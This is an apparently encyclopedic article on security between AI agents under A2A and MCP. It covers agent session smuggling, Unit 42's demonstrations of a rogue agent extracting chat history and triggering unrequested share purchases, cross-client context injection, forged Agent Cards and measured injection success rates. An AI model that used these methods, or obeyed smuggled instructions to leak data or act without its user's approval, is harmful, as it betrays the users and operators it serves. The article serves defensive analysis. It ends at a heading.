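# Security of communication between AI agents: session smuggling and delegation chains

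## How AI agents exchange messages and hand over tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, such as reading documents, calling other software and sending messages. Since 2025, companies have been connecting agents from different organisations so that one agent can hand part of its work to another. A travel assistant might pass the planning of a drive to a mapping company's agent, which might pass a question about roadworks to a third agent. Because a language model reads the messages, a hostile party can slip instructions into an exchange and get the model to follow them. Each hand-over also carries some authority to act for a person or organisation, called the principal. The principal's identity and the limits they set on that authority can be lost as the task moves from agent to agent.

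Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is the main protocol in this area. It lets agents find one another, log in and delegate tasks over the web. The client agent starts an exchange, and the remote agent, which often runs on another company's servers, receives the task.

### One exchange, stage by stage

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, divides an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. The specification itself is organized by operation, but the stages make an exchange easier to follow. An example from *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, can illustrate them. A planning agent needs a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls, and delegates the job to a vendor's agent that it has never dealt with before.

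To make its agent discoverable, the vendor publishes an Agent Card, a structured text document at a fixed path on its own web domain. The card describes the agent's identity and skills, lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, and names the kinds of login it requires. The planning agent fetches the card, looks for a suitable skill, and takes the first listed address whose transport it supports. Everything on the card is the vendor's own description of its agent. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies exactly how to sign a card, but signing remains optional, and a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) stresses that whether to trust the key holder with the job is a separate decision.

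The planning agent then authenticates by one of the methods listed on the card. It may present an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), an OAuth token (explained below) or, under mutual TLS, a certificate, with the vendor's server presenting one in return. These credentials travel with the web request that carries the message, but outside the message. They cover a single hop, or one step from one agent to the next. If the routing agent hands part of the work to a traffic agent, it logs in there under its own name, and the traffic agent can verify only its immediate caller.

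In the initiation stage, the planning agent sends a message. An A2A message has one or more parts, which may hold text, a file or structured data, and a role, which is either "user" or "agent". A client agent takes the "user" role, as a person would, so the remote agent cannot tell from the role whether a human wrote the message. The remote agent can answer a simple request with a message, which ends the exchange. For anything longer, it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier, a current state, a history of messages and, eventually, outputs, which A2A calls artifacts.

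The remote agent also returns a context identifier (contextId in the protocol), which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation. A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, part of the official documentation, explains that a remote agent built on a language model can use this identifier to decide which earlier messages the model sees again. A session is a series of messages in which the earlier ones are remembered. The A2A specification has no separate session object and uses the context identifier to mark which messages belong together. Normally only two parties share a context identifier. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, the manual for one commercial implementation, describes each broker (MuleSoft's name for a coordinating agent) as generating new context and task identifiers for the requests it receives, so a chain of three agents has two conversations, each with its own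 context identifier.

While a task is running, the planning agent can see little beyond the task's state. It can request the state at intervals, keep a connection open to receive updates as they occur, or register a web address to which the routing agent posts them. The updates give the state, such as "submitted" or "working", and may include parts of the result. The routing agent need not disclose which map service it consulted, what else it did with the request, or whether it passed the task on.

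A task enters an interrupted state when the remote agent cannot continue without help. "Input required" means that a detail is missing, such as a departure time. "Authorisation required" means that the agent needs a credential or a person's approval for the next step. The planning agent may then answer, negotiate or refuse. If it is working on a task for another agent, it may instead interrupt that task and pass the request up the delegation chain. Ghumare notes two safeguards in the specification: credentials should arrive through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain can read the messages, and the interrupted state does not by itself authorise anything. Lotfi and colleagues note that a task can be resumed and interrupted again any number of times. A remote agent therefore has legitimate occasions to send text to the client before it delivers a result. In agent session smuggling,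 a malicious agent exploits these occasions to insert extra instructions between a legitimate request and its answer.

The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. Its context can continue, because a client may send a new message with the old context identifier and no task identifier, and the remote agent will open a new task with the same remembered history. This is convenient for the traveller who now wants the return journey, but it also means that closing a task does not remove what entered the conversation during it.

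### Agents and tools: A2A beside MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a second protocol that appears throughout the literature, connects an agent to tools and data sources such as databases, calendars and search functions. Anthropic published it in November 2024. Systems commonly use both A2A and MCP. In a diagram from the A2A Project, a user's request reaches one agent and then another over A2A, and the second agent uses MCP to work with its two tools.

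For security, the important difference between A2A and MCP is how much the client can know about the other side. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that agents collaborate without needing to share their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This lets competing vendors cooperate without exposing their methods. However, Lotfi and colleagues point out that the client cannot verify what a remote agent does with the data it receives, which credentials it accumulates, or how it arrived at the result. By contrast, they describe MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the full control of the host, the application that contains the agent.

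MCP servers can be opaque too. Companies such as Figma and Supabase run them for other people's agents, and users cannot look inside them. The protocols differ in the kind of request they carry. An MCP client calls a named function with set arguments, while an A2A client hands over a goal and leaves the method, including any further delegation, to the remote agent. The A2A specification could not guarantee transparency even if it required a log of the remote agent's reasoning, because a dishonest operator could send a false one. The stronger part of Lotfi and colleagues' complaint is that the specification makes many protective measures only recommended or optional, although the client has little else to rely on.

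The two protocols now also handle memory differently. Until this year, an MCP client opened a connection with a handshake, received a session identifier, and attached it to every later request. The specification of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the identifier. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Developers wanted the change for reliability and scaling, according to the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). Tools can still keep state between calls. A shopping tool, for example, can issue a basket number that the model sends back with its next call. The model can see this state, whereas the old session kept it hidden in the transport layer. The designers also dropped MCP's command for listing tasks because, without sessions, they could not safely restrict its results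 to the right caller, according to the notes on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026). A2A 1.0 added such a command and requires the server to return only tasks visible to the authenticated client. A2A is still built around continuing conversations, so attacks that depend on remembered history are relevant to it.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and describes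 production uses such as Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which hands long-running jobs to agents inside other companies' apps. The foundation promotes A2A and gives no traffic figures, so its announcement shows that A2A is in commercial use but not how much delegation takes place between unfamiliar agents. Older versions also remain in use. The JavaScript software kit reached 1.0 only in July 2026, and an A2A server must treat any request without a version label as version 0.3.

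### Identity, permission and instructions in text

Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines what that caller may do. The routing agent's certificate can prove that the agent belongs to the mapping company, but it does not show whether the agent may read the traveller's calendar.

On the web, authorisation across companies usually uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The person logs in at the authorisation server of the company that holds the account and approves a request such as "read calendar". The server then issues the application a token, usually a signed piece of data, which the application attaches to each request. The service that receives the request checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, and its scope (the actions and resources it covers). Most of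 these tokens work for anyone who holds them. A valid token also contains no information about why its holder is using it at that moment, and many attacks on agents exploit this.

A language model receives its principal's request, the developer's rules and other agents' replies as one sequence of text. Developers label the portions and train models to give certain portions more weight, which reduces the risk that a model will obey the wrong portion but does not eliminate it. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the model's input to get the model to follow it as an instruction. The text may be on a web page, in a document, in the description field of an Agent Card or in a remote agent's reply.

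The damage that follows often fits an older pattern called the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something induces a program that has it to act on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to store its debugging output under the name of the billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the planning agent holds a token for the traveller's calendar, and the routing agent's reply contains a sentence asking for next week's appointments. If the planning agent looks them up and sends them, every permission check passes, because the calendar service has received a valid token from its rightful holder.

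Security engineers look for such failures at trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a party they control to one they do not. One boundary lies between the planning agent and the routing agent. Another lies between the routing agent and the traffic agent, where the traveller's side cannot place a check. Conventional checks verify that the sender has logged in and that the message has the right form. An injected instruction can pass both because it is well-formed text from an authenticated sender.

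OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Its entry ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers the misuse of an agent's credentials and inherited authority. ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or intercept because authentication or checks on the messages' integrity or meaning are weak.

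### Three adversaries

The right defence depends on the attacker. The simplest case is a remote agent whose operator set it up to do harm. It can have a real domain, a correctly signed agent card and a working skill, and it may answer a dozen requests properly before it misuses one. Authenticating the agent confirms only its identity. A client can protect itself by limiting which agents it deals with, but it then gives up the open discovery that A2A was meant to provide.

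Restricting the list of partners protects much less against an honest agent that has been compromised. An attacker may have broken into its server, or its model may have read a poisoned document through a tool and now be following instructions in it. The agent's certificate, reputation and contracts are still genuine, and its operator may not know about the compromise. Clients that relax their checks for trusted partners are the most exposed.

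The third adversary, on which Lotfi and colleagues built their analysis, is a participant that obeys every rule of the protocol. Specifications mark requirements with the word MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY. In this threat model, every party meets all the requirements and recommendations and switches on every optional safeguard, including card signing. The adversary may be a client, a remote agent or an intermediary that acts as both, and it exploits only what the specification leaves undefined. A malicious remote agent can also behave this way, so the category is defined by conduct rather than motive. If an attack succeeds under these conditions, following the specification more carefully will not stop it. Either the specification must change or each developer must add a protection that it does not require. Lotfi and colleagues report eleven such weaknesses in A2A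 1.0. They examined the specification's text rather than running products, so their count does not show how many deployed agents already have their own protections.

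## Agent session smuggling: instructions hidden inside an open session

On 31 October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack it named agent session smuggling. A malicious remote agent can carry it out inside a conversation that the client agent has opened. The attack works because the client's model processes the messages the remote agent sends before its answer, and may follow instructions in those messages. The attacker steals no credentials, and Unit 42 said it found no vulnerability in A2A itself.

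### Extra turns between request and answer

Unit 42 describes three steps. First, the client agent starts a session with a normal request, such as a summary of market news. Second, the remote agent begins the work and, while the session is open, sends the client extra messages containing the attacker's instructions over several turns. Third, the remote agent returns the summary, and the exchange ends as the client expected.

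The middle step can look like one of A2A's ordinary interruptions. A research agent could reasonably ask which companies the summary should cover. If it asks what else the user has discussed that day, the question reaches the client in the same format and from the same authenticated sender. Unless the developer has added a separate check, the client's language model has to distinguish the two questions by judging whether a news summary requires the information.

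According to Unit 42, the attack is stateful, runs over several turns, adapts to the victim and stays hidden from the user. "Stateful" means that the agents remember earlier messages in the exchange, so the attacker can spread an instruction across several messages instead of fitting the whole deception into one. A later message can also build on something the client has already accepted or disclosed.

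An attacker with several turns can also ask for a little at a time. Unit 42 argues that a rogue agent can build false trust this way. It cites *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, as evidence that attacks spread over a conversation are much harder to stop. The attackers in that study were people. The finding may well carry over to attacks by agents, but Unit 42 did not test this by comparing a long exchange with a single message.

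The language model behind the remote agent can adapt the attack by basing each message on the client's last reply and on what it has gathered about the user. If the client refuses one request, the model can try a different approach. A person could type these messages by hand, but a model lets one operator run the attack against every client that connects.

The attack is hidden only because chat products usually show the user the client agent's final reply and leave out the messages between agents. A product that displayed those messages would expose the attack, and the client's log can record them either way. Unit 42's own evidence consists largely of log extracts in which the smuggled turns are clearly visible. This contradicts the claim by Underhill (2025), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, that smuggled instructions also bypass standard logging.

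### The two demonstrations

Unit 42 used the same two agents in both demonstrations. The victim was a financial assistant, and the attacker was a research assistant whose ostensible job was to find and summarise company news. *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of Unit 42's report, lists the components. The team adapted both agents from examples in Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, and connected them over A2A. The financial assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had four tools, for looking up a portfolio, looking up a customer profile, buying shares and selling shares. The research assistant had only Google Search and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, so the attacker did not need the stronger model.

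In the first demonstration, the research assistant tried to extract the financial assistant's chat history, its system instructions (the developer's standing directions to the model), and the names and technical descriptions of its tools. The user asked to see the portfolio and profile, then requested a briefing on AI market news, which the financial assistant delegated to the research assistant. The research assistant responded with a series of questions that looked like ordinary clarification, and the financial assistant answered them.

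In the financial assistant's log, row 10 holds the original query and row 28 the final result. Rows 11 to 27 alternate between function calls and function responses, which record the traffic between the two agents. Over these rows, or about eight rounds, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. Afterwards, the research assistant's log contained the entire session history. That history was sensitive because the user had begun by calling up a portfolio and a profile, and a summary of market news required none of it. The financial assistant leaked it just by answering questions, so a permission check on its tools would not have stopped the leak.

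In the second demonstration, the research assistant tried to get the financial assistant to buy shares without the user's knowledge. The user again asked for news, and the research assistant sent what Unit 42 calls additional processing requirements before supplying a summary. Row 7 of the log contains the request, and row 12 contains the legitimate response. Rows 8 to 11 show four further actions by the financial assistant, which acted as a confused deputy and bought 10 shares the user had not ordered. In a finished product, the user would probably have seen only the news summary and found the shares in the portfolio later.

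For the second attack, Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from the first attack.

But the second demonstration gives little support to the claim about long, adaptive conversations. Unit 42's screenshot highlights the call to the share-buying tool and the tool's response, so the four rows leave little room for gradual persuasion. One smuggled message may have been enough. If so, the demonstration shows that a remote agent can trigger a client's tool, but not that prolonging or adapting the conversation made any difference.

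### A hostile partner, a poisoned document and a stolen session

Smuggling is a form of prompt injection. In the more familiar one-shot form, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for an agent to read them. The two forms can have much the same outcome. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related attack in which a single planted product review caused browsing agents to place an order the user never made.

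A malicious remote agent receives the client's replies and can use them to choose its next message, whereas someone who plants a document usually cannot see how the agent reading it responds or revise the text during the task. However, a planted document can affect any agent that reads it, while a smuggler must first get the client to open a session.

Session hijacking is a much older attack on websites, in which an outsider obtains the identifier or token a server uses to recognise a logged-in user and presents it as their own. Developers defend against this by encrypting traffic, letting tokens expire quickly, or tying a token to a key that the thief does not have. These measures do not stop smuggling, because the smuggler is the party the client chose to contact and uses its own valid credentials. A separate weakness, which depends on how a server handles context identifiers, lets an attacker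 place text in another client's stored conversation.

Attackers can also combine these methods. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment in which one forum post caused a team of agents doing a shopping task to upload a live session credential. The attacker stole a session with a one-shot injection, without needing a malicious agent on the other side.

Some security guidance overlooks the practical consequences of this distinction. Pillar Security's risk catalogue entry *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* groups smuggling with cases in which an agent acts under another identity. Its recommendations include authenticating every hand-over and rejecting identity claims that do not match. Both checks are sensible protections against impostors, but Unit 42's research assistant had no need to pose as another agent, so it could have passed both and still asked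 for the chat history.

### How strong the evidence is

Unit 42 showed that the attack can work, but its report presents one successful run of each demonstration, without the number of attempts or a success rate. It also doesn't compare the results with other models or with a one-shot injection against the same victim. The team controlled both agents and used a financial assistant that could trade without the user's approval. If each trade had required approval through a channel outside the model's control, as Unit 42 recommends, the user could have stopped the purchase, but not necessarily the leak of the chat history.

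Palo Alto Networks promotes its own AI security products in the same article, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the danger but does not make the logs unreliable. The report names the framework, the models and the example agents, so another team could attempt an approximate replication.

Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild when it published its findings, but it called the barrier low because an adversary only needs to get a victim agent to connect to a malicious one. How hard that is depends on how freely agents choose their partners. An agent that searches the open web for a suitable skill may connect to a stranger. If a company uses only a few contracted agents, the attacker would have to compromise one of them, which is harder. Unit 42 rates the risk lower in systems where a single administrator controls every agent.

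The idea was not entirely new. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey from the same month, described an attacker who hijacks A2A exchanges and gets other agents to store a malicious website as a user's favourite shop. Unit 42 added a working example and the specific method of inserting instructions while a legitimate request is pending. Press coverage has added no further evidence. Underhill's article, for example, repeats the findings without any new test.

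No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, and no real-world case of smuggling is publicly known. One-shot injection is more widespread. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites an April 2026 Google study that found prompt injections on public web pages, some of them harmless pranks and others attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

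In the closest later measurement, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested what happens when an authenticated A2A agent sends another agent a malicious task. Han paired three agent programs with five commercial Chinese models and ran each of three versions of the attack 20 times on every pair, for 900 runs in all. Every target held fictitious sensitive files as bait.

| Outcome | Share of 900 runs |
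|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.11% |
| The model began the harmful part and then stopped by itself | 13.78% |
| The model complied, but the surrounding agent software blocked the action | 9.11% |
| The attacker obtained sensitive information | 27.00% |

The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the agent program. Attackers succeeded in 12% of runs against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. Hermes marked each incoming A2A message with a warning that the sender was untrusted. OpenClaw noted only that the message had come over A2A, and Claude Code, which has no built-in A2A support, added nothing.

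These figures do not measure how often smuggling succeeds. Han's attacker is the client and puts the malicious content in the task, whereas a smuggler is the remote agent and inserts it before the answer. A model might follow smuggled instructions less often because they arrive in a reply, which looks like information rather than a job, but gradual questioning might make it follow them more often. Han also designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes rather than the highest success rate, so 27% is not an estimate of the danger in ordinary use. The results do show that a valid A2A login and some text can be enough to make an agent act against its own operator, and that the software around the model strongly affects how often this happens.

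In October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated attacks on systems linked to organisations including Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 and the US federal government. In these attacks, one agent takes in a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts another internal agent. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting, while Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards it as essentially a kind of prompt injection.

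The flaw in Rapid7's tool scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. Google's tool could follow redirects to internal network addresses without checking them properly, which is a conventional software bug. Both companies have fixed the flaws. Mohiuddin's cases are also demonstrations, and in them the instruction moves forward along a chain instead of coming back while a request is open. They make it more plausible that commercial systems rely on the kind of trust that smuggling exploits, but they do not replicate Unit 42's attack.

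### Whether MCP is less exposed

Unit 42 claimed that smuggling exploits A2A's design "in ways that are not possible in MCP" because MCP servers generally handle each tool call in isolation and keep no session history. It also argued that MCP servers typically do not rely on AI models, so they cannot adapt their messages to the victim.

The first reason was already doubtful when Unit 42 wrote, because MCP did not drop sessions until July 2026. Model Context Protocol described the earlier design as a "bidirectional stateful protocol". The Agentic AI Foundation partly supports Unit 42 by describing sessions in the older protocol as a choice for each server's developer. Many honest developers may therefore have kept no history on their servers, but a malicious one could have chosen to keep it. Text that a tool returns can also remain in the client model's conversation, even if the server keeps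 no record of the call.

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Unit 42 itself, in a separate study of an MCP feature called sampling. Normally the client calls the server, but sampling lets the server send a prompt for the client's model to complete. Unit 42 built a malicious server that offered to summarise code, then connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which the study did not name.

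In one test, the server planted an instruction that stayed in the conversation and made the assistant talk like a pirate in later answers, a harmless effect chosen by Unit 42. In another, the server triggered a tool call that the user had not requested, which wrote a file to the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file only within the summary it produced, where the user was unlikely to notice. In both tests, the server still delivered the expected result. A third test made the model write about 1,000 words of fiction, which the user paid for but the chat window did not show.

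This study also has limits. Unit 42 tested one product and described sampling as underused. The fiction stayed hidden because that product condensed the tool's output before displaying it, which other products may not do. Sampling may also disappear, since the July 2026 release candidate proposed deprecating it, though the Agentic AI Foundation notes that deprecated features remain for at least 12 months.

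Although the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now stateless, a server can still add turns by asking for input in the middle of a call. MCP now permits this only while the server is processing a client's request. This rule prevents unprompted questions, but smuggling takes place between the request and the answer. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains the new procedure. The server returns a result marked "input required", together with its question and a token that encodes the state of the operation. The client then repeats the call with the answer and the token, so the server no longer has to remember the exchange.

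Unit 42's second reason describes how developers usually build MCP servers, not a limit of the protocol. An operator can put a language model behind a tool, and a client that sees only the tool's output may not be able to tell that the model is there.

MCP has some advantages over A2A. A function call usually gives a server less room for open-ended conversation than a delegated goal does. MCP's standard way to request missing information is to prompt the user, who may notice an odd question, whereas Unit 42's financial assistant answered the research assistant on its own. Smuggling therefore fits A2A more naturally, but the difference is one of degree, and none of these studies measured it by running the same attack over both protocols.

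## Protocol gaps: shared session identifiers and unverified agent descriptions

Agent session smuggling requires a client that contacts a hostile agent and a model that follows what the agent writes. Other attacks are possible because the A2A specification omits certain rules. In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues, at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, reported eleven such omissions in A2A 1.0.0. One of them lets a client read and write to another client's conversation. Two others concern the Agent Card, which may be the only information a client has when it chooses an agent it has never dealt with.

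### Turning the specification into a map of states

Omissions are hard to spot in a long prose document like the specification, so Lotfi and colleagues converted it into a finite-state machine. This model lists the states an exchange can be in, the events that move it from one state to another, and the requirements for each move. An analyst can then look for moves that should require a permission check but don't.

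Language models did most of the conversion, and people checked the output between stages. One pass through the text collected definitions, such as the possible states of a task, and another collected only sentences with a keyword such as MUST or SHOULD. After merging the two collections and checking them against the source, the team had 929 statements. Only 283 described a state or a change of state, and most of the rest specified which fields a message must contain. From the 283, the software built one state machine for each of the six stages of an exchange, then joined them and removed duplicates. The combined machine had 37 states and 76 transitions between them. One complete run cost about $41 in model fees.

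Five searches of this model for weaknesses produced 17 candidates. For each one, a verification step had to reconstruct the attack from moves in the model, confirm that every party could take part without breaking a rule, and search the specification for anything that would prevent it. This step rejected one candidate, and three authors reviewed the remaining 16 by hand. They found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevented, which left 11 confirmed weaknesses out of 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%.

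The team also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, an F1 of 84.6% is possible only if recall is 100%, so the calculation treats the 11 findings as a complete list of A2A's weaknesses. The true recall is unknown because there is no independent list to compare them with.

The usefulness of the state machine itself is better supported. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks, two runs produced nine candidates, and the verification step rejected all nine. The team also ran its software on 14 other protocols whose state machines researchers had already worked out. It recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions, but it produced 804 transitions in total. The team attributes the extra transitions to behaviour that the protocol texts define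 but the reference diagrams omit.

Lotfi and colleagues assumed an adversary who obeys every rule, which excluded attacks that depend on one developer's bug or on a safeguard that someone left off. Their count of eleven also depends on how they treat what the specification leaves to developers. The A2A Project leaves each agent to define what its clients may access. The team does not accept such vague hand-overs as deliberate design choices, so it records a missing protection as a weakness even where developers are supposed to devise their own. Someone who regards A2A as a message format and access control as the server's responsibility could accept the same facts and count fewer flaws.

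| Stage | Weakness | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody verifies the skills on an Agent Card |
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A valid signature does not establish whose key made it |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client can enter another's conversation |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | Updates can keep flowing to a client that has lost its access |
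| Task execution | Gap in result integrity | A client cannot verify a result that arrives in pieces |
| Task execution | Race between check and use | A task can change between the server's check and its next action |
| Task execution | Unverified notification address | A client need not prove that it controls the address to which the server sends updates |
| Interruption | Scope amplification | Permission can widen as an approval request passes between agents |
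| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Later agents cannot identify the original user |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can wait for one another indefinitely |
| Interruption | No time limit | An interrupted task can stay open indefinitely |

Lotfi and colleagues explain three of these in detail: context injection, unattested skills and identity loss. For each, they wrote a formal model that included A2A's existing protections, and checking software found a sequence of steps that violated the intended security property. When they added the missing rule, the property held. These checks test the logic of the rules as the team read them, and an executable test environment is left to future work.

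*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already applied a general threat-modelling framework to A2A, and *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) had described six attacks on systems that use it. Lotfi and colleagues know of no earlier work that modelled the protocol as a state machine.

### One client inside another's conversation

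Cross-client context injection exploits the context identifier, which labels a remembered conversation. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, maps this identifier directly to a stored conversation thread in its software. A client that can send a message under the identifier may therefore be able to access whatever the thread contains, unless the server checks the client's identity.

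In the attack below, client A is the traveller's planning agent from the earlier example, and client B belongs to another customer of the same mapping company.

1. Client A asks the routing agent for a route. The routing agent opens a task and returns a context identifier, X. Over several tasks, the conversation in X comes to include the traveller's home address, travel dates and preference for avoiding tolls.
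2. Client B logs in to the routing agent with its own valid credentials. It sends a message that contains X but no task identifier, which is the normal way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
3. The routing agent checks that the context and task identifiers are consistent. Since there is no task identifier, nothing can conflict with X and the check passes. The agent creates a new task in X for client B.
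4. The routing agent's model reads the history of X together with B's question. Client B receives an answer informed by A's history, which may disclose parts of it.
5. B's message and the reply remain in X. When client A later asks for the return journey, the model reads them as part of the same conversation and may follow a preference that B invented.

Client B can repeat this and alter the history further each time. Client A may have trouble noticing. If the server restricts each task to the client that created it, A won't see B's task when listing the tasks in X.

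How much B learns depends on what history the remote agent stores and how much of it the agent's model includes in its replies. A2A allows an agent to store history under a context identifier but does not require it, and an agent that stores no history cannot disclose any.

Lotfi and colleagues attribute the weakness to A2A requiring a server to verify a client's access to a task but not to a context. However, the specification's section on access control covers operations on "tasks and other resources" and requires an authorisation check on every request, which a developer could reasonably apply to contexts as well. But the specific checks it lists all concern tasks, and each agent may set its own boundaries. A server could meet the requirement by checking only whether B may send messages to the routing agent, which would still let B into X. The weakness is therefore real but narrower than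 the paper suggests. The specification arguably requires some protection for contexts, but it never establishes that a context has an owner.

### What the intruder needs, and what stops it

Client B needs an account with the same remote agent and a valid context identifier. Lotfi and colleagues assume that B has the identifier without explaining how B would get it. The need for this identifier limits the attack considerably, because nobody can realistically guess a long random one. The specification's examples generally use such identifiers, but its rules on contexts do not require them. A server may also accept identifiers that clients make up, which could be as predictable as a customer number. The A2A Project advises clients not to supply their own identifiers unless they understand how the server will handle them.

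Random identifiers can still leak, because they appear in task records and in the notifications that a server posts to a client's web address. Ghumare advises developers to label monitoring records with task and context identifiers, which helps them trace faults across several agents. But anyone who can read those records and has an account with the same remote agent then has everything the attack requires.

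Ghumare stresses that holding a task's identifier should not by itself grant access to the task. Lotfi and colleagues propose extending this principle to contexts. Under their proposal, the server records the authenticated client that created each context as its owner and checks the sender of every later message against that record. If the sender is neither the owner nor a participant the owner has authorised, the server must refuse the message and not use anything stored in the context. The owner can authorise others because some clients share a conversation on purpose.

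Developers can add this check today, since A2A doesn't forbid it. Alternatively, they can store each history under both the client's identity and the context identifier, so that B's message with identifier X opens an empty conversation belonging to B. This also keeps B from discovering which identifiers are in use. If a server that accepts identifiers from clients refused the message instead, B could find out by trying identifiers, because an unused one would work and one belonging to somebody else would produce an error.

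MuleSoft also limits the damage by using a separate identifier at each hop, so an identifier leaked from one conversation does not give access to the next conversation in the chain. Each conversation still needs a check that whoever uses its identifier is the owner.

An ownership check can separate clients only if the server can tell them apart. If a planning service acts for thousands of travellers but logs in to the routing agent with a single credential, the routing agent treats them all as one client. The check will then pass even if one traveller's request carries another's context identifier, so the planning service has to keep its users apart itself.

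Developers can overlook such checks even for tasks, as a recent fix to the official Java software kit for A2A shows. A message can refer to earlier tasks by their identifiers. According to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*, the kit used to attach those tasks to the request without checking whether the sender had permission to read them, so an unauthorised caller could find out whether a task existed. Version 1.2.0 adds the check. Lotfi and colleagues would not have counted this flaw, because the old code broke a rule of the specification. Quarkus mentions no ownership check for contexts in the new version. The kit also allows access to tasks by default if the developer has not installed an authorisation component, so a server running the latest version may still give clients access to each other's tasks.

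### What a signed Agent Card proves

Context injection requires the attacker to share a remote agent with the victim. An attacker who operates a remote agent can instead try to make clients choose it, most obviously through its Agent Card.

To sign a card, the publisher first puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that everyone works from the same text. The publisher then uses a private key to compute a signature and attaches it to the card. The client recreates the standard form, obtains the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the agent's address or a word of its description after signing, the check fails.

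The signature links the card to a key, but the client still has to establish whose key it is. A card may include a web address for downloading the public key, so an impostor can sign a forged card with a new key, link to the matching public key, and produce a valid signature. The signature shows who published the card only if the client gets the key from a source it already trusts, such as a stored list of providers' keys, or confirms that the key's address belongs to the provider. The specification permits such a list but does not require one.

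Other organisations offer to make this link, including AGNTCY, an open-source project that develops identity software for agents. It wraps the Agent Card in a credential called an Agent Badge, which an issuer signs and others can verify without a prior relationship. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cautions that a valid badge establishes where the card came from but doesn't establish whether the badge's issuer should be trusted.

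Look-alike agents exploit clients that skip these steps. In a technique called shadowing, which Ghumare attributes to a Palo Alto Networks report, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send tasks. A client that accepts only cards signed with the trusted provider's key will reject the copy, because the new address invalidates the old signature and the attacker cannot produce another with that key. A client that accepts unsigned cards, or any valid signature, lacks this protection. A client that fetches the card from the provider's own domain should get the genuine one, but a client that searches a catalogue relies on the catalogue's operator to keep copies out, and A2A defines no standard registry.

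A genuine card can also change after a client has approved it. The provider, or someone who has stolen its key, can alter the description or address and sign the card again, and the new version will pass the same check. Clients routinely replace cards, because the A2A Project recommends checking for a new version when the stored copy expires. Some agents also offer logged-in clients an extended card, whose contents may differ from client to client. The project recommends that clients use it in place of the public card for the rest of the login session. An operator could therefore show reviewers a harmless public card and send a different one to a chosen victim.

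A client can catch such changes by storing a fingerprint of the card it approved and not using any different version until someone has reviewed it. The specification's rules on signing and caching do not include this check. The review would delay legitimate updates, so the check suits a company with a few contracted agents better than a client that searches the open web.

### Skills that nobody has tested

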